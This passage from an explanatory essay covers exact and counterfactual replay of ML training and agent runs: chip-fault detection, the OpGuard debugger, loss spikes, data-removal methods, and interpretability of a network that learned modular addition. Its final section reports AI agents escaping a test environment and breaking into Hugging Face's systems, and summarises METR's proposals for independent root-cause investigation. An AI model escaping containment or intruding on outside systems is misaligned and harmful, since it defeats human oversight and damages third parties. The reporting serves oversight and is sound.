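If the average varies widely, the researchers need more runs or more questions before they can say anything firm about the procedure.

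Chang and colleagues found that a single run can rank data recipes wrongly. When they ranked pairs of recipes by average compliance, using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of comparisons. One model typically missed its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from each other. Using three base models per recipe reduced the error to 1.99 points.

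Sampling several training runs can't bring back a particular model, however. Users of a deployed model are affected by its weaknesses, which other runs may not share. Of the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million weights, two had sudden spikes in their loss and unusual test results. An exact replay of one of these would reproduce the spike every time, so an engineer could stop just before it and look for the cause. The engineer would still need the other runs to see that the spike was unusual.

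| Question | Practice that answers it |
|---|---|
| Did the published data and code produce this model? | Exact replay |
| At which step did this model's behaviour appear? | Exact replay, with measurements added |
| How often does this training method produce the behaviour? | Several runs from different seeds |
| Does one method usually work better than another? | Several runs of each method |

Sampling several training runs and reproducing one exactly can both take a lot of machine time. If a behaviour appears in 20% of runs, three runs will miss it about half the time and ten runs about 11% of the time. OPEN-1B's reproducible run used roughly as much machine time as five ordinary ones. Replay on matching hardware adds much less, so a developer who uses it could also do some sampling.

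Researchers need both when they want to know what a change in training does. Suppose they replay a run exactly but leave out one set of documents near the start, and the new model refuses a prompt that the original answered. The change caused the difference in this run. But since even a one-bit change can alter many of a model's predictions, leaving out almost any other documents might have had the same effect. Sellam and colleagues recommend a paired design for such questions. For each of $n$ seeds, the researchers compare a model trained with the change to one trained without it, and average the differences:

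$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(L'_j - L_j\right)$$

Here $L'_j$ is the score with the change and $L_j$ is the score without it. If removing the documents makes refusals more common across many seeds, their content probably matters. If refusals increase in some runs and decrease in others, the original difference may only show that the run was sensitive to being disturbed.

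## What replay has been used to find out

Most of what people have learned from replay so far concerns faults in chips and software. Engineers find these faults by running the same steps twice on the same inputs. A deterministic system should produce the same bits both times, so a mismatch means at least one run went wrong. Researchers who want to know why a model learned a behaviour have to change an input, which makes the results harder to interpret because even an irrelevant change can produce a different model.

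### Finding chips that compute wrongly

A damaged processor can return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The chip may work normally most of the time, but one wrong gradient can affect every copy of the model at the next update. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, estimated that such events would affect training every week or two because Google was using so many chips. The training system was fully deterministic, so engineers could repeat a suspect calculation and check whether the answer changed.

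In earlier large runs, Google sometimes needed many hours to find a faulty machine, and then had to repeat every step it might have corrupted. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster method. If the measurements from a training step look suspicious, the system immediately repeats that step. It then compares checksums of each chip's intermediate results from the two executions to find where the corruption began, and removes the faulty chip from the job.

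Google usually identified a faulty chip within a few minutes. It replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. If the checksums match, an intermittent fault is unlikely, and engineers can look for the cause of the problem in the data or the training method. However, a chip with a permanent defect could make the same mistake twice, so catching it would require repeating the step on another chip.

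### Looking for the first difference

Few training systems are as tightly controlled as Google's. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a debugging tool for the more varied software at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They developed it after incidents such as one in which a gradient-size alarm went off more than 3,000 steps into a training run on about a thousand GPUs. Expert developers spent five days changing settings and swapping kernels without finding the cause.

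The cause was a race in the kernel that computes gradients for the token embeddings, the rows of weights that represent each token. In a race, two parts of a program use the same memory and the result depends on which gets there first. This one damaged a few rows, and only when rare patterns of tokens appeared. At the next step, the loss differed from a correct run's by only 0.00001. By the time the two loss curves had visibly separated, most of the GPUs held wrong numbers, so knowing where the problem became visible was little help in finding where it began.

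OpGuard compares two runs one tensor at a time. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a layer's output. The comparison works as follows:

1. A short trial finds operations that occur in both runs, such as attention or normalization.
2. OpGuard fixes the seeds, the data order, the choice of library kernels and the order of sums across GPUs.
3. Both runs start from the same checkpoint. At each operation, OpGuard computes a short fingerprint of the numbers that go in and come out.
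4. OpGuard pairs up the operations in the two logs, allowing for small differences in their order, and reports the first pair whose fingerprints differ.

OpGuard deliberately leaves the timing of custom kernels uncontrolled. Zhou and colleagues argue that a correct kernel should give the same bits whatever the timing, so any difference indicates a fault. An ordinary atomic addition in a custom kernel counts as a bug by this standard, although the rounding differences it causes are often harmless.

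The fingerprints use an operation called XOR, which compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. For example, 0101 and 0011 give 0110. OpGuard XORs the whole tensor into one 32-bit number. Changing any single bit in the tensor changes the fingerprint, and a random corruption would go undetected about once in four billion cases. But XOR ignores order, so the fingerprint stays the same if two rows swap places.

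Fingerprints make the comparison practical. Saving every tensor would have made training about 3,000 times slower, while taking fingerprints at every operation made it 1.8 to 1.95 times slower. OpGuard's usual mode skips operations that engineers trust and adds 25% to 45% to training time.

ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 faults that simpler methods had not resolved. In nine cases, they compared two runs of the same program. In the other 11, they compared the faulty run with one that used a different setting, an earlier version of the code or another training framework. The runs differed from the first step in 13 cases, so a short replay was enough for most of these faults.

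| What engineers noticed | First tensor that differed | Cause | Search by hand | With OpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash because two arrays had different sizes | Mask that assigns tokens to experts | Faulty hardware flipped one bit | 14 days | 30 minutes |
| Loss drifted on one type of machine | Sum combined across GPUs | GPUs added in a different order | 3 days | 10 minutes |
| Run diverged as soon as it resumed from a checkpoint | Optimizer's step counter | Two variables shared a name, which set the counter to zero | 3 days | 5 minutes |
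| Tokens went to different experts in two frameworks | Counts used in assigning tokens | The frameworks divided the counts differently | 4 hours | 5 minutes |

The times in the last column are engineers' rough estimates of how long they spent inspecting the result, so they exclude replay time. Reliable records of the manual search exist for only 11 of the 20 cases. Still, these uncertainties are too small to account for a reduction from days to minutes.

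Engineers still have work to do after the first difference is found. In the first case in the table, the flipped bit sent a token to the wrong group of experts, and the crash came about 30 operations later in a seemingly unrelated part of the program. Engineers followed the differences through the log from operation to operation, then tested the suspect operation repeatedly to confirm that the hardware was at fault. In the second case, neither order of addition was wrong. OpGuard had found where the runs separated, but the engineers had to decide whether the difference was an error.

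A replay in which nothing goes wrong does not prove that the original run was sound. One hardware fault appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay left out the faulty machine. Measuring a run can also hide a fault that depends on timing. When Zhou and colleagues tested a version of OpGuard that made all devices wait for one another at each measurement, four of the 20 faults no longer occurred.

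OpGuard can also monitor communication between chips during ordinary training, slowing the training by at most about 1%. This mode has found 21 machines with silent data corruption, all of which had passed their manufacturers' health checks.

### Replaying loss spikes

The loss often spikes during large training runs, and it may or may not recover. Engineers have used replay to test whether a spike comes from the data, the state of the model or both.

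In *PaLM*, Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) report that the loss spiked about 20 times while they trained a Google language model with 540 billion weights. After a spike, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it began and skipped 200 to 500 batches, including those from just before and during the spike. The loss did not spike again at that point.

PaLM's researchers concluded that a spike in the training loss needs a combination of particular batches and a particular state of the weights. Skipping some batches had prevented spikes, but it also meant that the weights were in a different state when training reached the next batches. To test the skipped batches separately, the researchers trained on them from a different, earlier checkpoint, and the loss did not spike. PaLM was well suited to such tests because training could resume from any checkpoint with bitwise identical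 results.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a more persistent series of spikes in the training of a 375-billion-weight model at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. An automatic monitor restarted training from a recent checkpoint whenever the loss stayed too high for ten steps. One spike, near step 199,555, raised the loss from 0.9 to 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 ten times, and six of those attempts reached step 199,538. Five of the six spiked there or within the next few steps.

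The six replays did not all behave the same way, as bitwise identical replays would have, so small differences probably entered after the checkpoint. These differences almost never prevented the spike, so the state saved at step 199,500 and the batches that followed it evidently made a spike very likely, whatever the exact rounding.

Engineers got the run past this point by going back further, to step 196,000. If the replay used the same batches in the same order, those batches did not cause a spike by themselves, which agrees with the PaLM test. But more spikes followed a few hundred steps later. Engineers resumed the run more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500, and got past the next spike only after going back to step 200,000. The longer rollbacks probably changed the state enough to avoid each spike without removing whatever made the model prone to them.

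In the first phase of pretraining, 184 of the 267 spikes happened on branches that the engineers later abandoned by going back to a checkpoint. A log that kept only the steps leading to the final model would leave out those 184 spikes.

In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied the underlying weakness in smaller models, with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights. They raised the learning rate to make spikes more common. When they skipped the batches that set off a sudden spike and restored an earlier optimizer state, another spike came a few steps later. Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well.

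Changing the model worked better. The researchers had been using a version of RMSNorm without the learnable weights that normally rescale its output. Adding these weights greatly reduced the sudden spikes in five pairs of runs with matching seeds. A difficult batch may therefore set off a spike, while the model's design determines how easily that happens.

This does not contradict the success of skipping batches in PaLM. Chowdhery and colleagues found that the loss did not spike again at the same point, but the run still had about 20 spikes, so some of the later ones may have been earlier spikes that were only postponed. The findings may also not fully carry over to large models at normal learning rates, as Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues acknowledge.

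They also found a slower failure that rounding helps cause. Over a long run, a common optimizer can push all of a model's logits up or down together. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but rounding can change them. Suppose two tokens have logits of 0 and 0.5, which gives them probabilities of about 38% and 62%. If both logits rise by 256, they become 256 and 256.5. The next number bfloat16 can store above 256 is 258, so both round to 256 and the two tokens become equally likely.

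To test this explanation, the researchers changed only the precision of the last part of the model, which computes the logits. Training failed earliest when that part was entirely in bfloat16, and later when its weights were stored in FP32 but the calculation was in bfloat16. It stayed stable in all five runs when the whole calculation was in FP32. An engineer debugging a failing run may therefore find that the failure disappears when they replay it in a more precise format.

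### Changing what a model learned from

Counterfactual replay can also test whether a particular part of the training data contributed to a behaviour. In the Pythia paper, EleutherAI studied gender bias by resuming several models from late checkpoints and replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% or 21% of the training text. It then compared the finished models with the originals on a test of how strongly a model prefers sentences that express stereotypes.

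The changed text reduced the measured bias in models of every size, most clearly in the larger ones. Since the models all changed in the same direction, the pronouns themselves probably had an effect. Resuming late saved EleutherAI most of the computation, but as a result the experiment shows only that text near the end of training can shift this kind of bias, and not how much the pronouns in the first 79% contributed.

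Testing every document in this way would require a separate replay for each one. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) use derivatives to estimate the effects of many changes at once. Each training example $i$ has a weight $a_i$, which is normally 1 and would be 0 if the example were left out. They choose a result $\phi$, such as the finished model's loss on one prompt, and calculate how quickly $\phi$ would change if each $a_i$ changed slightly.

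The calculation works backwards through the run. Write $s_t$ for the training state before step $t$, including the optimizer, and $\lambda_t$ for the rate at which $\phi$ changes with $s_t$. Then

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}, \qquad \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial a_i} = \sum_t \lambda_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_i}$$

The first equation calculates how much the state at one step affects the final result, using the same quantity from the next step. The second adds up example $i$'s direct effects on the state at every step that uses it, each multiplied by how much that change in the state affects the final result.

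In the one-weight model trained on examples A and B, the step on A moved the weight from 0 to 0.5, and the step on B then moved it halfway towards 3, to 1.75. The step on B also halved A's effect, so the derivative for A is 0.25. Subtracting that from 1.75 correctly predicts a weight of 1.5 without A. The derivative for B is 1.25, which correctly predicts 0.5 without B. Subtracting both derivatives predicts 0.25 for a model trained on neither example, but the true value is 0, because removing B also changes how much of A's effect survives. The same kind of error can grow in real models when researchers remove many examples together.

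Going backwards through a run needs its training states in reverse order, and storing all of them would take far too much space. Engstrom and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which stores some states and recomputes the rest. For a run of eight steps, with states numbered 0 to 7 before each step, a simple version goes as follows:

1. During training, store states 0, 4, 6 and 7.
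2. Use states 7 and 6, then delete them.
3. Replay one step from state 4 to get state 5. Use states 5 and 4, then delete them.
4. Replay three steps from state 0 to get states 1, 2 and 3, but store only 2 and 3. Use states 3 and 2, then delete them.
5. Replay one step from state 0 to get state 1 again. Use states 1 and 0.

This procedure never stores more than four of the eight states at a time, and it repeats five steps. For a run of $T$ steps, REPLAY stores about $k \log_k T$ states and repeats the equivalent of about $\log_k T$ training runs, where the researcher chooses $k$. With 1,024 steps and $k = 32$, it stores about 64 states and repeats the equivalent of about two training runs. The calculation relies on deterministic replay, because a recomputed state that differed from the original would belong to another run.

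Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) use these derivatives in *MAGIC* to predict the effect of removing part of the training data. They train the model once, run REPLAY for a chosen result, and add up the derivatives for the examples they want to remove. To check the predictions, they choose many random sets of examples, retrain the model without each set, and compare the predicted results with the real ones.

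For small removals, such as 1% of the data, the rank correlation between predictions and results was above 0.9. A correlation of 1 would mean that the method ranked all the removals in the right order of effect. Earlier methods' predictions often correlated only weakly with the results. The tests covered small image classifiers and the fine-tuning of language models, so they don't show that the method works equally well for pretraining a large language model.

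MAGIC's predictions are this accurate even though changing one bit of one weight can alter many of an image classifier's predictions. Derivatives are useful only when small changes in the training data produce roughly proportional changes in the result. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often fails this condition, so they adjusted the model's design and the training method to make the result change more smoothly with the data. Fine-tuning may also help because it starts from a model that is already past the most sensitive early stage of training. MAGIC's predictions therefore apply to a carefully prepared training run, which someone investigating an existing model may not have.

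Removing data is more complicated when a model learns from its own actions, because later experiences can carry the influence of the one removed. *D'BEAST* (2026) studies this by removing logged experiences from a small learner. Suppose a learner turns left at a junction, receives a reward, and then turns left another 99 times because of it. If a researcher deletes only the first experience and replays the other 99, the learner will still come to prefer left. The first reward would seem to have hardly mattered, even though it started the habit. As with stored rollouts, the researcher would have to let the learner make new choices from that point on to see what would have happened without it.

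### Changing one step in an agent's run

Counterfactual replay takes much less computation once a model has finished training, because the model only has to generate its answers again, not repeat its training. For example, suppose an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, has booked the wrong flight. An investigator suspects step 4 of the 12 in the log, where a search returned prices in the wrong currency. They restore everything as it was after step 3, correct the prices, and let the agent continue. If it now books the right flight, the wrong prices may have caused the failure.

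If an agent's choices are partly random, one successful replay is weak evidence that a correction fixed the failure. Suppose the agent books the wrong flight in 60% of attempts, whatever currency the prices are in. If an investigator corrects the currency and replays a failed run with new random draws, the replay will still succeed 40% of the time, and the investigator could easily credit the correction.

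Restoring the random stream, the sequence of draws used in the original run, removes much of this problem. The investigator first replays the run without the correction. If the model's arithmetic and the tools are also deterministic, the agent fails exactly as before. The investigator then makes the correction and replays the run with the same draws, so any change in the outcome must come from the correction. The investigator may also need to restore the tools' random state, as Liu and Lu did in their tests with simulated apps.

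Even so, the random draws may stop corresponding to the same choices soon after the correction. If the agent's next message is one token longer than before, every later token is chosen with the next number in the sequence, so a number that originally chose the currency might now choose the departure date. Computing each draw from the seed and the step number keeps the steps aligned, but the words within a step can still shift. An irrelevant edit, such as an extra space in the search result, could therefore also turn a failure into a success.

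The investigator can deal with this by repeating the experiment, for example by continuing the run from step 4 with 50 different seeds, once with the wrong prices and once with the correct ones for each seed. If the agent books the right flight in 20 of the 50 runs with the wrong prices and in 45 with the correct ones, the prices clearly matter. If the numbers are 20 and 22, the original replay probably succeeded by luck.

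### Separating the effect of an edit from the disturbance

Editing a document during training raises the same problem on a larger scale, because even a tiny change can grow as training continues. A bitwise replay therefore shows that the edit caused the difference, but not that the edited document's content mattered.

When replay is inexact, researchers can compare an edit's effect with the variation between unedited reruns. In a bitwise replay, unedited reruns are identical, so researchers can instead compare the edit's effect with that of irrelevant edits of the same size.

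Suppose a researcher removes 100 documents about medicines, and the finished model's refusal rate on medical questions rises by 3 percentage points. She then runs 20 more replays, removing 100 randomly chosen documents each time. If the refusal rate in those replays typically moves up or down by 2 points, a rise of 3 is not very unusual. If it typically moves by half a point, removing the documents about medicines probably had a real effect. The random removals should be at the same stage of training as the original one, because an early disturbance usually has more time to grow.

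Smaller effects need averages over many pairs of runs. If the difference between an edited and an unedited run has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from one seed to another, the average of $n$ pairs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For an average effect of $\delta$ to be twice the standard error, the researcher needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

pairs. With a standard deviation of 2 points and an effect of 1 point, that is 16 pairs, or 32 runs. For an effect of half a point, it is 64 pairs. Few researchers could afford that many full pretraining runs of a large model, but short replays from late checkpoints or small fine-tuning jobs are often within reach.

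Measuring soon after the edit also reduces the number of runs needed, because the disturbance has had little time to grow. A researcher could save and measure the model 50 steps after the changed batch. This would show what the model first learned from the documents, but later training might strengthen or erase that effect.

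## Why reproducing a behaviour does not explain it

A researcher with enough paired runs can establish that removing 100 documents about medicines makes a model refuse more medical questions, and still not know how the model decides what to refuse. This is true even though few sciences offer access as complete as an exact replay does. She can read any number at any step of a training run, or change one input and see what follows, whereas a doctor can't go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it.

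In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward makes this kind of access central to explanation. He argues that explaining something means showing how it would have been different if something else had been different. A barometer's reading falls before a storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain. Woodward calls a change an intervention if it alters the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Counterfactual replay comes closer to this ideal than most laboratory experiments, because everything before the change is bit-for-bit identical.

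Such a record contains everything that happened in the computation. Whether it explains the behaviour depends on what someone wants to know about the behaviour.

### Four questions about one behaviour

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes errors called shortcuts, in which a network gets good results from features that have little to do with its task. For example, a network might classify scans as cancer or not cancer using non-medical information left in the image. Suppose a hospital stamped a small mark on scans from its cancer ward, and a network trained on many of these scans has now given a healthy patient a 93% probability of cancer.

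Replay recovers everything that happened, including the scan, the weights and every intermediate number leading to 93%. It can also show whether a faulty chip was responsible.

Counterfactual replay can also show what caused the result, one change at a time. If an engineer blanks out the mark and the score drops to 10%, the mark made a difference. She can then retrain the network without the marked scans, but changing the data also disturbs training in general, and that can affect the outcome too. Retraining is therefore not, in Woodward's terms, a clean intervention on what the scans contained. She also has to think of testing the mark in the first place, and even 30 features that she could keep or remove give about a billion combinations to try.

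Finding out which rule the network learned is harder. The engineer's test fits the rule "a mark means cancer", but it also fits a rule about any bright patch in a corner, or about marks on scans of dense tissue. All these rules give the same score for this scan, so repeating the calculation can't show which one the network learned. She needs other scans for which the rules give different scores, or an account of what the network computes.

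People can sometimes answer the last question, what the network will do on new inputs, without knowing the rule. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue that scientists can establish from its performance that an opaque method is reliable, much as they can trust a microscope without understanding its optics. They add that other methods must provide independent checks. Astronomers can compare a neural network's image of a black hole with images that other algorithms produce from the same radio data, and a hospital can compare its network's output with biopsies. But good results on marked scans are poor evidence of how the network will perform at a hospital that doesn't use marks, and only someone who knew about the shortcut would expect it to fail there.

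### What replay makes transparent

Philosophers call the gap between having a computation and understanding it epistemic opacity. Paul Humphreys introduced the idea for computer simulations in 2004, calling a simulation opaque when "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder). Replay removes part of this obstacle by making each step available, but nobody can inspect them all. Training OPEN-1B took roughly $4 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. A person checking one per second would need about 120 trillion years.

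Humphreys later gave a stricter definition, which Ratti quotes. A process is essentially opaque to someone at a given time if that person, because of their nature, can't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". A replay makes every element available but doesn't show which are relevant. Humphreys also described a representational opacity in neural networks, which arises because a network builds its own internal representations. Ratti reports that this opacity includes ignorance of the details of how the weights were updated. A good log supplies those details, but the representations remain just as hard to read.

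Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) offers a more useful division. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a system follows as a whole. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, including its hardware and input data. The three look different for the program that trains a network and for the network that results:

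| Transparency | Training program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Developers know the algorithm, because they chose it. | Usually nobody knows the algorithm. |
| Structural | The source code shows how the program carries it out. | Every weight is visible, but people can't say what the weights do together. |
| Run | Exact replay provides it. | Exact replay provides it. |

The functional and structural knowledge in the first column comes from the source code, and people had it before any replay. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that students in a first machine-learning course often write their own training code. For the second column, Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, considers a network fully transparent in one sense, since anyone can look up its weights and compute with them. But people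 lack an interpretation of those numbers that would let them understand how the parts contribute to the output.

In other cases, run transparency is the kind that is missing. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by having a computer check 1,834 graphs, which took more than a month. Nobody could follow the whole run, but Duede and Davey note that Appel and Haken knew how the program examined each graph, because it did what they would have done by hand.

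Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that has never misclassified a graph and declares all 1,834 colourable within a minute. An observer could say which graph the network was processing but not how it reached its verdict. An exact replay would give the same verdict but no further reason to believe it. They propose that a model write out a proof and that an ordinary, well-understood program check it. This would establish that the answer is correct but would not make the model any less opaque.

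It must be possible in principle to work out a network's algorithm from a complete run, because the weights determine everything the network does. But a network that has memorised its answers and one that calculates them can carry out the same sequence of matrix multiplications on different numbers. To tell them apart, someone has to find a description of those numbers that shows the difference.

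### Why full access to training may not be enough

Duede and Davey see nothing mysterious in how people train a network. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how the network learns. These claims are compatible, because a designer may know the update rule exactly and still not know why the loss suddenly falls at step 9,000, or why training reaches one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well.

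Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system, in which a fixed rule moves the weights from one state to the next, and trace the difficulty to three properties:

- Small differences in the initial weights can lead to very different results. They compare this to a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a slight shift decides which side it rolls down.
- Each update builds on the results of earlier ones, so the effect of one batch can grow, shrink or disappear later.
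- The course of training depends on the data, so an account of learning on one body of text may not hold for another.

Exact replay restarts a training or inference run from the same state and produces the same behaviour every time. That is enough for an engineer who wants to watch the behaviour emerge. Explaining why the run produced that behaviour instead of another also requires knowing the boundary between the conditions that lead to each, and nobody has mapped these boundaries for a large network.

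Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be permanent, because removing the three properties would change how networks learn. The work on metagradients gives this some support, because Engstrom and colleagues had to alter the model and the training method before derivatives could predict the effects of data well. But some aspects of training are predictable even when the weights are sensitive. The PolyPythias models improved at about the same steps in nearly every run. Stein and Raidl deliberately leave "understanding" undefined, so their argument covers both the path of a single weight and broad patterns such as the speed of learning, but it seems much stronger for the path of a single weight.

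### A network that learned to add

A small network that learned to add shows what an explanation can include that a replay does not. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Totals wrap round after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon learned those pairs but got nearly all the others wrong. Thousands of steps later, with no change in the data or settings, it began to get the others right too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

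The log for this run can omit the batch order, because every step used all the training pairs. In an exact replay, the jump comes at the same step each time, and the researcher can record every weight leading up to it. She can also vary the settings to see what the jump depends on. In the experiments by Nanda and colleagues, it depended on weight decay or something else that discourages memorisation. A researcher could discover all this by replay and still not know what the network had learned to do.

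Nanda and colleagues found that out by examining the weights. When they described the network's internal numbers as combinations of waves, a few frequencies stood out. In their main network these were $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$. With $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$, the network adds $a$ and $b$ as follows:

1. It represents each number by its position on five waves, as $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and $\sin(\omega_k a)$, and does the same for $b$.
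2. It multiplies and combines these values to get the position of the sum, using school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$$

$$\sin(\omega_k(a+b)) = \sin(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) + \cos(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$$

3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$, added up over the five frequencies.

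When $c$ is the right answer, the cosine is 1 on every wave. If all five waves counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2. With only a single slow wave, $k = 1$, the scores would be 1 and 0.998, which barely separates the two numbers.

This account predicts that removing a frequency should harm the network's performance only if it is one of the five. Nanda and colleagues removed each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn, and the loss rose only when they removed one of those five. An engineer who had only replay could have run the same 56 tests, but would have had no reason to think of frequencies.

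The algorithm also helps explain the sudden jump. At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do if its output used only the five frequencies. This score began to improve long before the network did better on unseen pairs. The network mostly memorised for about 1,400 steps and then gradually built the wave calculation until about step 9,400. The jump came during the next 4,600 steps, while weight decay removed the memorised answers. Hindsight logging could add the same measurement to any replay, but only after someone had identified which frequencies to keep.

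The waves account for about 95% of the variation in the network's logits, so the description isn't perfect. The task also involved mathematics that people already understood, and the network was small enough to study in full. But the description covers all four questions about this network reasonably well, including what it will do with a pair that wasn't in its training data.

### Two algorithms for one task

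Another network may solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. With ordinary attention, a network used roughly the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that both numbers always received equal weight, the network used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

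A 12-hour dial shows how the Pizza algorithm works. To add 1 and 3, mark both on the dial and find the point halfway between them. It lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that gives 4. To add 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the halfway point is the centre of the dial and has no direction at all. The score for each answer $c$ therefore has an extra factor that the Clock lacks:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\omega_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$$

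The factor is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite, so the network needs several frequencies that cover for one another.

Both kinds of network can get all 3,481 possible sums right, so even a complete list of their answers wouldn't reveal which algorithm each one used. A replay of their internal calculations would contain the difference, but Zhong and colleagues had to design measurements to detect it. One tested whether the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers being added. When they varied the width of the network and the strength of attention, they found that networks switched sharply between the algorithms, and that some matched neither exactly.

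*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later explained how the Pizza algorithm's middle layer works. Each unit contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the units approximate an integral.

Others doubt that there are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the various solutions are versions of one method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. A follow-up, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), argues that networks with fixed attention and networks with learned attention represent the problem in equivalent ways. The disagreement is partly about the right level of description. A single abstract method may be enough to predict the answers, but working out which internal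 change would break a particular network requires the details.

Disagreements like this make it important to test explanations. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of networks that had learned to combine reorderings of five objects. They tried to turn each explanation into a proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy, using less computation than checking every input would take. None of the competing explanations published earlier gave a useful guarantee. Their new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. It was presumably incomplete or wrong for the other 55%, although replay would have reproduced the behaviour of those networks just as well.

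### Behaviour with no shorter description

Some processes may have no explanation of this kind. Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) discusses patterns that follow from a system's rules and starting conditions but that people can derive only by simulating the system. Stephen Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than running it.

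Both ideas are easiest to see in a row of black and white cells that update together, step by step. Under a rule that Wolfram numbers 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the row starts with one black cell, the pattern stays symmetrical, so the centre cell's two neighbours always match and the centre is white at every later step. We therefore know its colour at step one million without simulating anything. Under rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour was white becomes black if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. A cell whose left neighbour was black becomes black only if the cell itself and its right neighbour were both white. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the centre cell here, so people who want its colour at step one million simulate all the steps before it.

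If neural networks are like the cellular automaton rule 30, replay is as good an explanation as anyone will get. Bedau's *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008) says such cases have incompressible explanations, which follow the web of causes step by step. On this view, people who want an explanation shorter than the run misunderstand the kind of system they are studying.

The addition network shows that this isn't true of every trained network. Its training took thousands of steps that nobody could have followed by hand, yet a description that fits on a page predicts its answers. The network may well have looked irreducible before Nanda and colleagues found that description, so failing to find a shortcut is only weak evidence that there is none.

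Their result is about the finished network, so training could still be irreducible. Networks that start from different seeds settle on different frequencies, and researchers have no formula to predict exactly which ones will survive. But Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that frequencies with strong initial signals and gradients were more likely to survive, and that fairly simple equations described how the frequencies competed. The outcome is therefore partly predictable, which is less than a full replay provides but more than Wolfram's idea would suggest for a fully irreducible process.

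The example is also weak evidence about how much of a large language model has a short description, because addition follows a rule that the network can learn. No rule leads from "Australia" to "Canberra", so a model has to store the answer, and an explanation of how it answers questions about capitals will include a long list. Large models probably contain some compact algorithms, many stored facts and much in between. If so, irreducibility will limit some explanations, but it is no reason to stop looking for others.

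### What investigators ask for

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 28 July, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports the access that METR thinks such researchers need, which includes more than the ability to reproduce the behaviour.

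| Access | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| Running the models and reproducing the behaviour in similar situations | When the behaviour occurs and how often |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | What happened |
| Interviews with staff | Which safeguards were in place and what developers knew |
| Running classifiers over the training data | Whether similar incidents occurred during training |
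| Ablations, meaning training again without some of the data | Whether that data contributed to the behaviour |

METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

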